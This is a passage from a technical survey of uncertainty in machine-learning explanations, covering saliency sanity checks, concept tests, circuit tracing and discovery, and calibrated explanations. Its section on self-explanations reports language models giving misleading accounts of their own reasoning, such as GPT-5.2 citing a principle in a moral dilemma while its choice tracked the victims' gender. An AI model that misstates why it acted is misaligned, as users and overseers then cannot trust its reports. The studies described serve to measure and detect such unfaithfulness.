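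The approximation worked well for all five explanation methods tested when the noise was in the weights, but it often failed when the noise was in the inputs. On car fuel-consumption data, gradient saliency did not vary under small input noise, because the network was made of linear pieces and the gradient is constant within each piece. On handwritten digits, the gradient-based heatmaps varied as much under minute noise as under larger noise. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so make the gradient jump.

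Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the weights can substitute for the variation between retrained models. But the analyst chooses the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, and doubling it quadruples the estimated variance. Unless data justify the choice of $\sigma$, the result measures sensitivity to noise and cannot serve as an error bar.

### Which network does the spread describe?

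Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the score of the one network a hospital uses at a rate of 0.3, while ten retrained networks give rates between −0.1 and 0.2. The rate of 0.3 is still exactly right for the hospital's network. The spread across the retrained networks is refitting variance, which describes the training procedure.

If the hospital instead uses the average score of all the networks, the average of their gradient heatmaps is the exact gradient of that score, so the spread among those heatmaps is not an error in the average heatmap either. Dropout samples are less directly related to the deployed model, because engineers normally turn dropout off when they deploy a network.

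The versions may also predict different classes. If one classifies a face as happy and another as surprised, heatmaps for their predicted classes explain different scores, so the spread between heatmaps reflects differences in both the predictions and the explanations. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tried explaining the correct expression instead of the predicted one, and the heatmaps changed little in their example.

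### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

A small spread can also mean that the explanation method ignores most of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Gradient saliency changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps looked the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any network.

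An edge detector's output would have a standard deviation of zero across Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's ensembles, so it would count as perfectly certain under their method. Guided Backpropagation's low spread is therefore no evidence that its explanations are good.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Much of the similarity comes from the formula, which multiplies by $x_i - b_i$. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets zero attribution from any network, and a white digit on a black background will show up in the heatmap whatever the network has learned.

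In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Integrated gradients still produced heatmaps that showed the digits clearly and that an analyst could have mistaken for sensible explanations.

Some researchers responded by trying to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the product of gradient and input, which largely removed the leftover image structure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, including the version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT's rules.

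*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the task can confound the test's comparison, and constructed tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method based on one kind of image, because if the object's edges are the right answer, a good explanation of a trained network may resemble an edge map too. But a user still cannot tell from such a heatmap whether the network was trained.

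The check is still used. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), for example, applied it to a new attribution method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because a program that used the weights as the seed for a random pattern would pass.

### A heatmap for the best possible model

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, sought to explain the best possible model rather than any particular trained network. They trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits and used Deep SHAP to explain why each network classified one image as a 2. They also computed the highest and lowest plausible attribution for every pixel. The gap between the two shrank as the number of training images grew, and was negligible by 10,000.

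Their guarantee has the form

$$P\big(\phi(f^*) \in C\big) \geq 0.95$$

where $f^*$ is the model with the lowest expected error on new data, $\phi(f^*)$ is its explanation, and $C$ is the reported set. They offer three ways to construct $C$, each with its own conditions.

The frequentist version collects every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and reports the range of their explanations. It requires a bound $\epsilon$ on how far any model's training error can be from its expected error. The model with the lowest expected error then has a training error at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum, so a collection with that cutoff includes it. Finding the whole range is difficult for neural networks, and an approximate search can make the reported range too narrow.

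The Bayesian version starts from a prior over models, draws models from the posterior, and reports the middle 95% of their explanations. It needs exact draws, which are rarely feasible for neural networks.

The digit example therefore uses a conformal version, which needs only the prior. It draws a network from the prior, uses it to relabel the real images, trains a new network on those labels, and measures how far apart the two networks' explanations are. After 100 repeats, the 96th smallest distance becomes the margin around the original explanation. The 95% guarantee holds on average over networks drawn from the prior.

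All three assume that some model in the class matches the real process. Marx and colleagues tested coverage with linear models, 100 records and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Coverage if the prior has the wrong mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of refitted models | 51% | 0.25 | – |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 | – |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 | 75% |
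| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 | 99% |

The top row shows the risk of reading an ensemble's spread as an interval for the true value. The frequentist interval is safe but about four times as wide as the other two, which makes it much less useful.

The digit example does not test coverage, because nobody knows the best model's heatmap. One of the priors gave networks purely random weights. Such networks would label digits more or less arbitrarily, so a guarantee of 95% success averaged over their labellings need not apply to real digits. The other prior centred on a partly trained network, which is more realistic. If the 95% applies to each pixel separately, about 39 of the image's 784 pixels will fall outside their intervals on average.

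### Testing for a concept

A heatmap may highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the shape. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed testing such concepts directly. The method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". For stripes and zebras, it has five steps:

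1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the units' outputs) at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved along $v$. This sensitivity is $\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$, where $a(x)$ holds the activations and $h$ is the rest of the network.
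5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

If a layer has two units and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), a photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 and counts as positive. If 90 of 100 photographs are positive, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any two sets of photographs will produce some vector, even if neither has a common theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a vector with no consistent effect. Another version of the test compares the scores with those of random vectors.

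### What a significant score means

A significant result is evidence that, for this network, this layer and this set of striped photographs, the average score over random sets is not 0.5. The effect may still be small, because the score ignores the size of each sensitivity, and adding runs, which takes only computing time, can make a slight difference from 0.5 significant. If scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is 0.9 after 20 runs and 4.5 after 500.

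The striped photographs also stay the same in every run, so the test does not account for the choice of concept photographs. Even a fixed set of unrelated photographs would make all 500 vectors point in a similar direction, and this alone could move the average away from 0.5.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that this kind of test gives significant results too easily. They chose two pairs that seemed unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and TCAV's t-test found both significant at every layer they tested. They proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept photographs many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as extreme as the original labels do. Combined with their own measure of sensitivity, this test found no significant layers after correction for multiple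 tests.

Nobody knows whether the network ignores colour in aprons, so some of the t-test's results may have been correct. But most of the improvement came from the permutation test. With the paper's sensitivity measure, 93% of the results for sharks were still significant before correction under a t-test, compared with 13% under the permutation test.

Pfau and colleagues' measure takes a step along the vector and records the change in probability, instead of relying on the gradient. They tested it on images of lymph nodes with artificially altered contrast. At the layer where TCAV did worst, their measure ranked pairs of images correctly by their sensitivity 92% of the time, against 45% for TCAV. At three other layers, their measure scored 83% to 91%, and TCAV 68% to 70%.

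A concept test may be carried out correctly and still measure the wrong concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that a vector labelled "striped" can also encode another concept, such as red, or stripes in one part of the image. Vectors for the same concept also behave differently at different layers. The researchers recommend testing several layers and checking how the vectors for related concepts overlap. In a skin cancer example, overlapping concepts made the results uninterpretable, and the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a vector meant.

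### When more photographs do not help

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how the results vary with the number $N$ of random photographs. They proved, under some technical conditions, that the variance of the vector and the variance of each image's sensitivity both fall in proportion to $1/N$. Experiments on images, tables and text were consistent with this.

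The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is about zero. A better vector brings the estimated sensitivities of these images closer to zero, but their signs are still about equally likely to be positive or negative, and the score depends only on the signs. For stable scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the results.

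*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends using all the photographs for one vector and replacing the yes/no count with a smooth one. Each image contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is its sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ is one divided by the standard error of $S$, the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior preference for any value.

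Their formulas allow a direct comparison. Take an image whose true sensitivity is positive, but only 0.4 times the standard error of an estimate that uses all the photographs:

| Contribution of this image | Average | Standard deviation between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, sign only | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Five vectors from a fifth of the photographs each, signs averaged | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| One vector, smooth count with $\alpha$ set to match the five-vector average | 0.57 | 0.18 |
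| One vector, smooth count as a probability | 0.61 | 0.28 |

Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging five vectors reduces the variation, but a smooth count can give the same average with less variation and only one vector. The version that gives a probability varies more. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many photographs the analyst uses. Under the formula, one run could legitimately give 0.1 and the next 0.9, and a reader couldn't tell from either result that the concept has no effect.

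The sensitivities themselves stabilize as $N$ grows. If analysts reported their average size with a standard error, as well as the share that are positive, readers could tell a negligible effect from an uncertain one. Kim and colleagues noted in their original paper that a score could account for the size of the sensitivities, but they chose the share because it is easier to interpret.

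## Language models: circuits, attribution graphs and self-explanations

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a deep neural network, so researchers can explain its output from its internals, as they do for image models with heatmaps and concept tests. They can also ask the model to explain its own output. These two kinds of explanation fail in different ways, so they need different measures of uncertainty.

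### A readable stand-in for one prompt

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, approached this problem at the AI company Anthropic by training a second network to imitate part of the first. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLP layers:

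$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of that layer's output. The vector $a^\ell$ contains the activations of the transcoder's units, called features. JumpReLU sets small activations to zero, and training penalises active features. As a result, only a few hundred of the 30 million features built for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active at a typical token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

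The transcoder imitates the MLP layers imperfectly. In a smaller test model, replacing the layers with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and adds back the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's imitation. With these corrections, its output exactly matches the original model's. The attention patterns and corrections change with the prompt, so the resulting explanation is local.

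An attribution graph shows how the stand-in reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the strength of the connection. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges. A pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

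In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and also a more direct one. Because a graph describes the stand-in model, they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

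### What error nodes leave unexplained

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It shows that something influenced the answer, but not what it was or where it came from.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the size of this gap with a replacement score, the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that runs entirely through features. Suppose a feature supplies 70% of the input to the answer and an error node supplies 30%. If the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. One of their example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives credit for partly explained paths.

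These scores measure how closely the surrogate fits the model. A score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph has a 61% chance of being right, and it gives no uncertainty range for any edge. Repeating the calculation with the same transcoder and prompt would give the same graph and score, so there is no sampling variation from which to calculate a confidence interval. A transcoder trained from another random seed might divide the computation into different features, but a single graph's score does not measure that variation.

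Even a perfect score would not prove that the stand-in works like the original, because two models can reach the same output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues tested the similarity by making the same changes inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

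Attribution graphs sometimes miss the most interesting step. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, but nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they do not explain how those patterns arise. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

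Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a useful warning, but it is the developers' own judgement about prompts they chose, so the figure is not the probability that a new graph is correct. They also describe their published examples as a biased sample of cases where the method succeeded.

The tools have since spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides open software tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for building transcoders and graphs at scale. *ADAG* (2026) aims to automate the descriptions of graphs, which researchers have mostly written by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*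 (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, but it still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit, and their judgement is another source of variation that the scores do not measure.

### Circuits for a whole task

Circuit discovery produces a global explanation, the claim that a small part of the network performs a task across a whole population of prompts. A standard task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a key to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit is a set of connections, called edges, between the model's components.

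To measure an edge's importance, researchers run the model on a prompt $x$ and on a corrupted version $x_{\text{corr}}$ with, for example, different names. They then repeat the first run with only this edge's value taken from the corrupted run. The edge's importance is the average change in the model's score for the right answer:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))\,\big]$$

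where $M_e$ is the value on edge $e$ and $Y$ is the score. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. Even a small model has tens of thousands of edges, so most methods approximate these effects from gradients.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether published circuits behave as their discoverers hoped. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains edges that matter no more than randomly added ones.

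| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Predicting a variable name in Python documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Choosing the right name ("Mary") | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Completing a range of years | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Two circuits that programmers had built into artificial models passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The four circuits in the table were far better than random subnetworks, but they were not the compact, self-contained mechanisms that the word "circuit" implies. Researchers could remove about half of the edges from the year circuit without making it less faithful.

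In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes unless the test detects a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real problems. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model does better, not by how much, so a circuit with large errors in both directions can pass while one that is always slightly worse than the model fails.

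### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate whose target is the circuit for all prompts of the task. They repeated the discovery process on varied data for three models and three tasks, and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
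|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement from one dataset | 0.56 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 |
| Rephrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, perhaps partly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the original prompts.

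The instability starts with individual edges. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with the gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the final step applies a cut-off to the averages, and a tiny change in an average can move an edge across it.

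Changing the method's settings had much larger effects. For the year task in a version of Llama 3.2, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. For the name task the lowest overlap was 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence that good circuits differ.

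Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which is higher than their own average under resampling.

Better approximations can reduce the noise. The popular method EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edges, multiplying the average gradient between the corrupted and original inputs by the total change in the edge's value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the value during that step. Suppose an edge's value is $t^2$ when the input has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from corrupted to original, and the score is the square of that value. The score rises by 1 in total, of which EAP-IG assigns 0.67 to the edge and the new method assigns exactly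 1. In tests on four models, circuits from the new method overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

A stable circuit can still be misleading if the model handles different phrasings differently. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in a task where GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural nouns. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If the model uses one circuit for half the prompts and another for the rest, every large sample will produce the same blend, and an interval around it will be narrow even though the blend matches neither circuit. This may be why rephrasing appeared to have so little effect in the earlier study.

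Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way to phrase the task. Training models with fewer connections did not clearly help, because it increased the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks as well as between circuits for different templates of the same task.

### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what this instability would mean for a company that used circuits to document how its AI system works, as the EU's AI Act might require. He ran circuit discovery on the name task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

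Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers, and an auditor who received both statements could not tell which to believe.

The 95% interval for the disagreement rate is narrow, at 72.5% to 73.8%, but Mahale notes that it applies only to this grid of settings, not to other models, tasks or choices. Repeating the analysis with new random seeds, the usual remedy, would have missed nearly all of the disagreement. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the measure of a circuit's performance lowered it by 14.

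The median pair of circuits overlapped by only 4%, partly because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges cannot have an overlap above 1% with one of 1,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the main group of layers, the statements still disagreed 27% of the time. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits did carry information, but not enough for an audit that should give the same result when repeated.

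*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes circuits more stable by leaving out components whose membership is uncertain. In 40 runs on each of 100 classes of photographs, the average overlap was 0.973. These runs differed only in random seed, so the result shows the method has little computation error in image networks. It does not address the disagreement between settings that Mahale found.

### Explanations that the model writes

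A self-explanation is a text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. Anyone who can send the model a message can request one, so it needs no more access than a model-agnostic method. But the model produces the explanation, so replacing the model also replaces the explanation method, and a model that cannot write text, such as a random forest, cannot produce one. Self-explanations are also not clearly local or global, because each accounts for one answer but often appeals to a general principle.

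*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations describe real reasoning. A model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to a record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also make the answer less accurate, in which case the explanation is for a different answer from the one the model would otherwise have given. The paper concludes that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. This is a strong reason not to read self-explanations as introspection, but people can still test whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour.

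One test of self-explanations inserts a detail into the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful when it mentions the inserted detail if and only if the detail changed the decision. The paper adopts a 2025 measure by Siegel and colleagues, which is the correlation, over a dataset, between whether the detail changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 but also 10 of the other 80. The correlation is then 0.58. A model that mentions every detail gets no credit, because its mentions carry no information about which details mattered. The paper also uses this criterion as a reward in training.

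Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases from seven datasets, such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

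$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 9/30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information unavailable to other models, which weakens the claim that they are only plausible stories.

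However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

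Each model answered each case only once, so some apparent unfaithfulness may come from random variation in its answers. Random variation is a less likely explanation for the dilemma, because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. GPT-5.2's overall rate of misleading explanations was 7.7%, with a 95% interval of 7.0% to 8.5%. The interval describes the average over thousands of pairs of cases and does not identify which explanations are misleading.

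Researchers are also starting to combine written explanations with evidence from inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds circuit graphs for sentences of a model's written reasoning to detect where the text diverges from the model's computation. An apparent divergence could also come from errors in the replacement model used to build the graph.

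### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

There are two easy ways to attach a number to a self-explanation. One is to ask the model how confident it is. The other is to request the explanation many times, with some randomness in the wording, and count how often the same reason appears.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model refuses an applicant, and all 20 sampled explanations give low income as the reason, each with a stated confidence of 95%. When the bank edits the application, the model still refuses with a higher income but approves with a different postcode. The explanations all agreed, but none mentioned the postcode, even though changing it reversed the decision.

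A second model makes the same decisions on the original and edited applications, but its explanations cite the postcode 12 times and income 8 times. These explanations are less consistent than the first model's but more faithful.

Agreement between samples measures only computation error. If all 20 explanations cite income, the bank can be 95% confident that the model would cite it at least 86% of the time. If all 1,000 of 1,000 explanations cite it, that bound rises to 99.7%. The extra samples make the bank more certain about what the model will write, but not about why it refused the applicant. Agreement between different models is no better evidence of the reason, as the matching explanations from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show.

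A model's stated confidence is also ambiguous, because "95% sure" could refer to the decision or to the explanation. If the prompt specifies the explanation, the bank can check calibration by measuring whether about 95% of the explanations given with 95% confidence pass a test such as editing the cited detail. Until someone runs that check, the number is just more text from the model that wrote the explanation. For any one applicant, editing the application gives more direct evidence than the model's stated confidence.

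### Quality scores beside explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and people who cannot see the image, such as blind users. The models usually answered first and then wrote an explanation, which other models scored.

The first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model confirms when asked yes/no questions about the image. The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, citing shadows and a clock without giving the time on it. The second model confirmed half of the visual details, so fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with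 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. The product of the two scores, 0.29, would give a user reason to be careful.

In a user study, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each condition had 30 participants per dataset. On a set of everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores alongside the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and reduced the rate at which participants believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Both figures exclude "unsure" responses. Randomly generated scores did not help as much, so the benefit came from the information in the scores and not just from seeing a number.

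Relabelling the scores as a general "AI confidence" made little difference to participants' decisions, which fits what the scores measure. He and colleagues checked them against whether the answer was correct, so they express predictive uncertainty, even though they are calculated from the explanation. They do not measure whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could guess "afternoon" from the wording of the question and then describe the clock accurately. Its explanation would get a high score even though it had nothing to do with the guess.

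## Explanations that carry the prediction's own uncertainty

The loan model gives a low earner without an existing loan a 0.4 chance of approval. Relative to the average of 0.55, TreeSHAP attributes −0.20 to low income and +0.05 to the absence of a loan, with no computation error. But predicting refusal for every such applicant will still be wrong 40% of the time. An interval around an attribution describes only the attribution's uncertainty, so it can be very narrow even when the prediction is little better than a guess. Some methods therefore report both uncertainties together, and others explain where the prediction's uncertainty comes from.

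### Noise, ignorance and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that the features cannot account for, as when the bank approves some low earners without loans and refuses others. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, usually because the model has seen too few similar cases, and more data reduces it.

Aleatoric uncertainty, often called irreducible uncertainty, is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. If the bank recorded only income, the outcome for a low earner would have a variance of 0.21. Also recording existing loans lowers the average variance to 0.20.

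A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, the bank should approve 40% of the applicants with a predicted probability of 0.4. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. If the bank approves 55% of all applicants, a model that gives every applicant 0.55 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Calibration is also a property of a population, so a single approval or refusal does not show whether 0.4 was the right probability for that applicant.

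### Calibrated Explanations

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) argue in *Calibrated Explanations* that explanations of a badly calibrated model are of doubtful value for making decisions. Their method therefore first corrects the model's probabilities, using a calibration set of labelled cases held back from training.

The correction, called Venn-Abers calibration, fits a step function from the model's scores to the outcomes. A higher score can never get a lower probability. Since the new applicant's outcome is unknown, the method fits the function twice, first counting the applicant as a refusal and then as an approval. The two fits give a lower probability $p_0$ and an upper probability $p_1$, which the method combines into one estimate:

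$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

Suppose the calibration set contains four low earners with loans, one of whom the bank approved. For a new applicant of this kind, $p_0$ is 1/5 = 0.20, $p_1$ is 2/5 = 0.40, and the combined estimate is 0.33. The set also contains 99 low earners without loans, of whom the bank approved 40. For a new applicant in this group, the interval is 0.40 to 0.41.

To find a feature's weight, the method changes that feature and recalculates. It tries every other category of a categorical feature. For a numerical feature, it tries three typical values on the other side of a nearby threshold. If $\bar p_f$ is the average estimate for the changed versions, and $\bar p_{0,f}$ and $\bar p_{1,f}$ are their average lower and upper probabilities, then

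$$w_f = p - \bar p_f, \qquad \text{with interval } \big[\,p - \bar p_{1,f},\;\; p - \bar p_{0,f}\,\big]$$

| | Low earner with a loan | Low earner without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability interval | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Combined estimate | 0.333 | 0.406 |
| Weight of loan status | −0.073 | +0.073 |
| Interval for that weight | −0.077 to −0.067 | 0.006 to 0.206 |

Both columns compare the same two kinds of applicant, but one weight has an interval twenty times as wide as the other. The formula uses the intervals of the changed versions but not the interval of the applicant being explained, so the applicant with the more uncertain prediction gets the weight with the narrower interval. If both predictions could vary within their intervals, the loan's effect could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0. That range includes the actual effect of −0.2, which the narrow interval excludes.

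The weights also describe the calibrated model, so they do not explain a decision that the bank based on the uncalibrated score.

The method is still more informative than a plain list of weights. In Löfström and colleagues' example from diabetes data, a patient has a calibrated probability of about 0.6. A glucose level above 106.5 adds 0.11, while the patient's low age and few pregnancies each subtract about 0.07. The interval for blood pressure includes zero. A doctor can see that the prediction is a close call, partly because some features raise the probability and others lower it.

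### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of Venn-Abers calibration requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. As *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains, $p_0$ is the probability to use if the true outcome is a refusal, and $p_1$ if it is an approval. The one that matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach beyond yes/no outcomes.

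*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the interval must contain the true probability. That claim is too strong if "true probability" means the real approval rate among similar people. Suppose that rate is 0.40 for low earners without loans. With 99 calibration cases, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.05, but the interval is only 0.01 wide, so it would contain 0.40 for about one calibration set in six. The width shows how much one more case could change the estimate. This helps identify applicants with few precedents, but the interval is far from a 95% interval.

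The guarantee does not cover the feature weights either. When the software switches an applicant's loan status, the altered applicant is not a draw from the population, so exchangeability no longer holds.

In experiments on 25 datasets, Löfström and colleagues measured how much the weights vary but did not test the intervals' coverage. Repeated runs with the same model and calibration set gave practically identical weights, so computation error was negligible. When they resampled the data and retrained, the weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.012 for random forests and 0.015 for boosted trees. They call this fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much. But a variance of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is slightly larger than the glucose weight in their example.

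### Later versions

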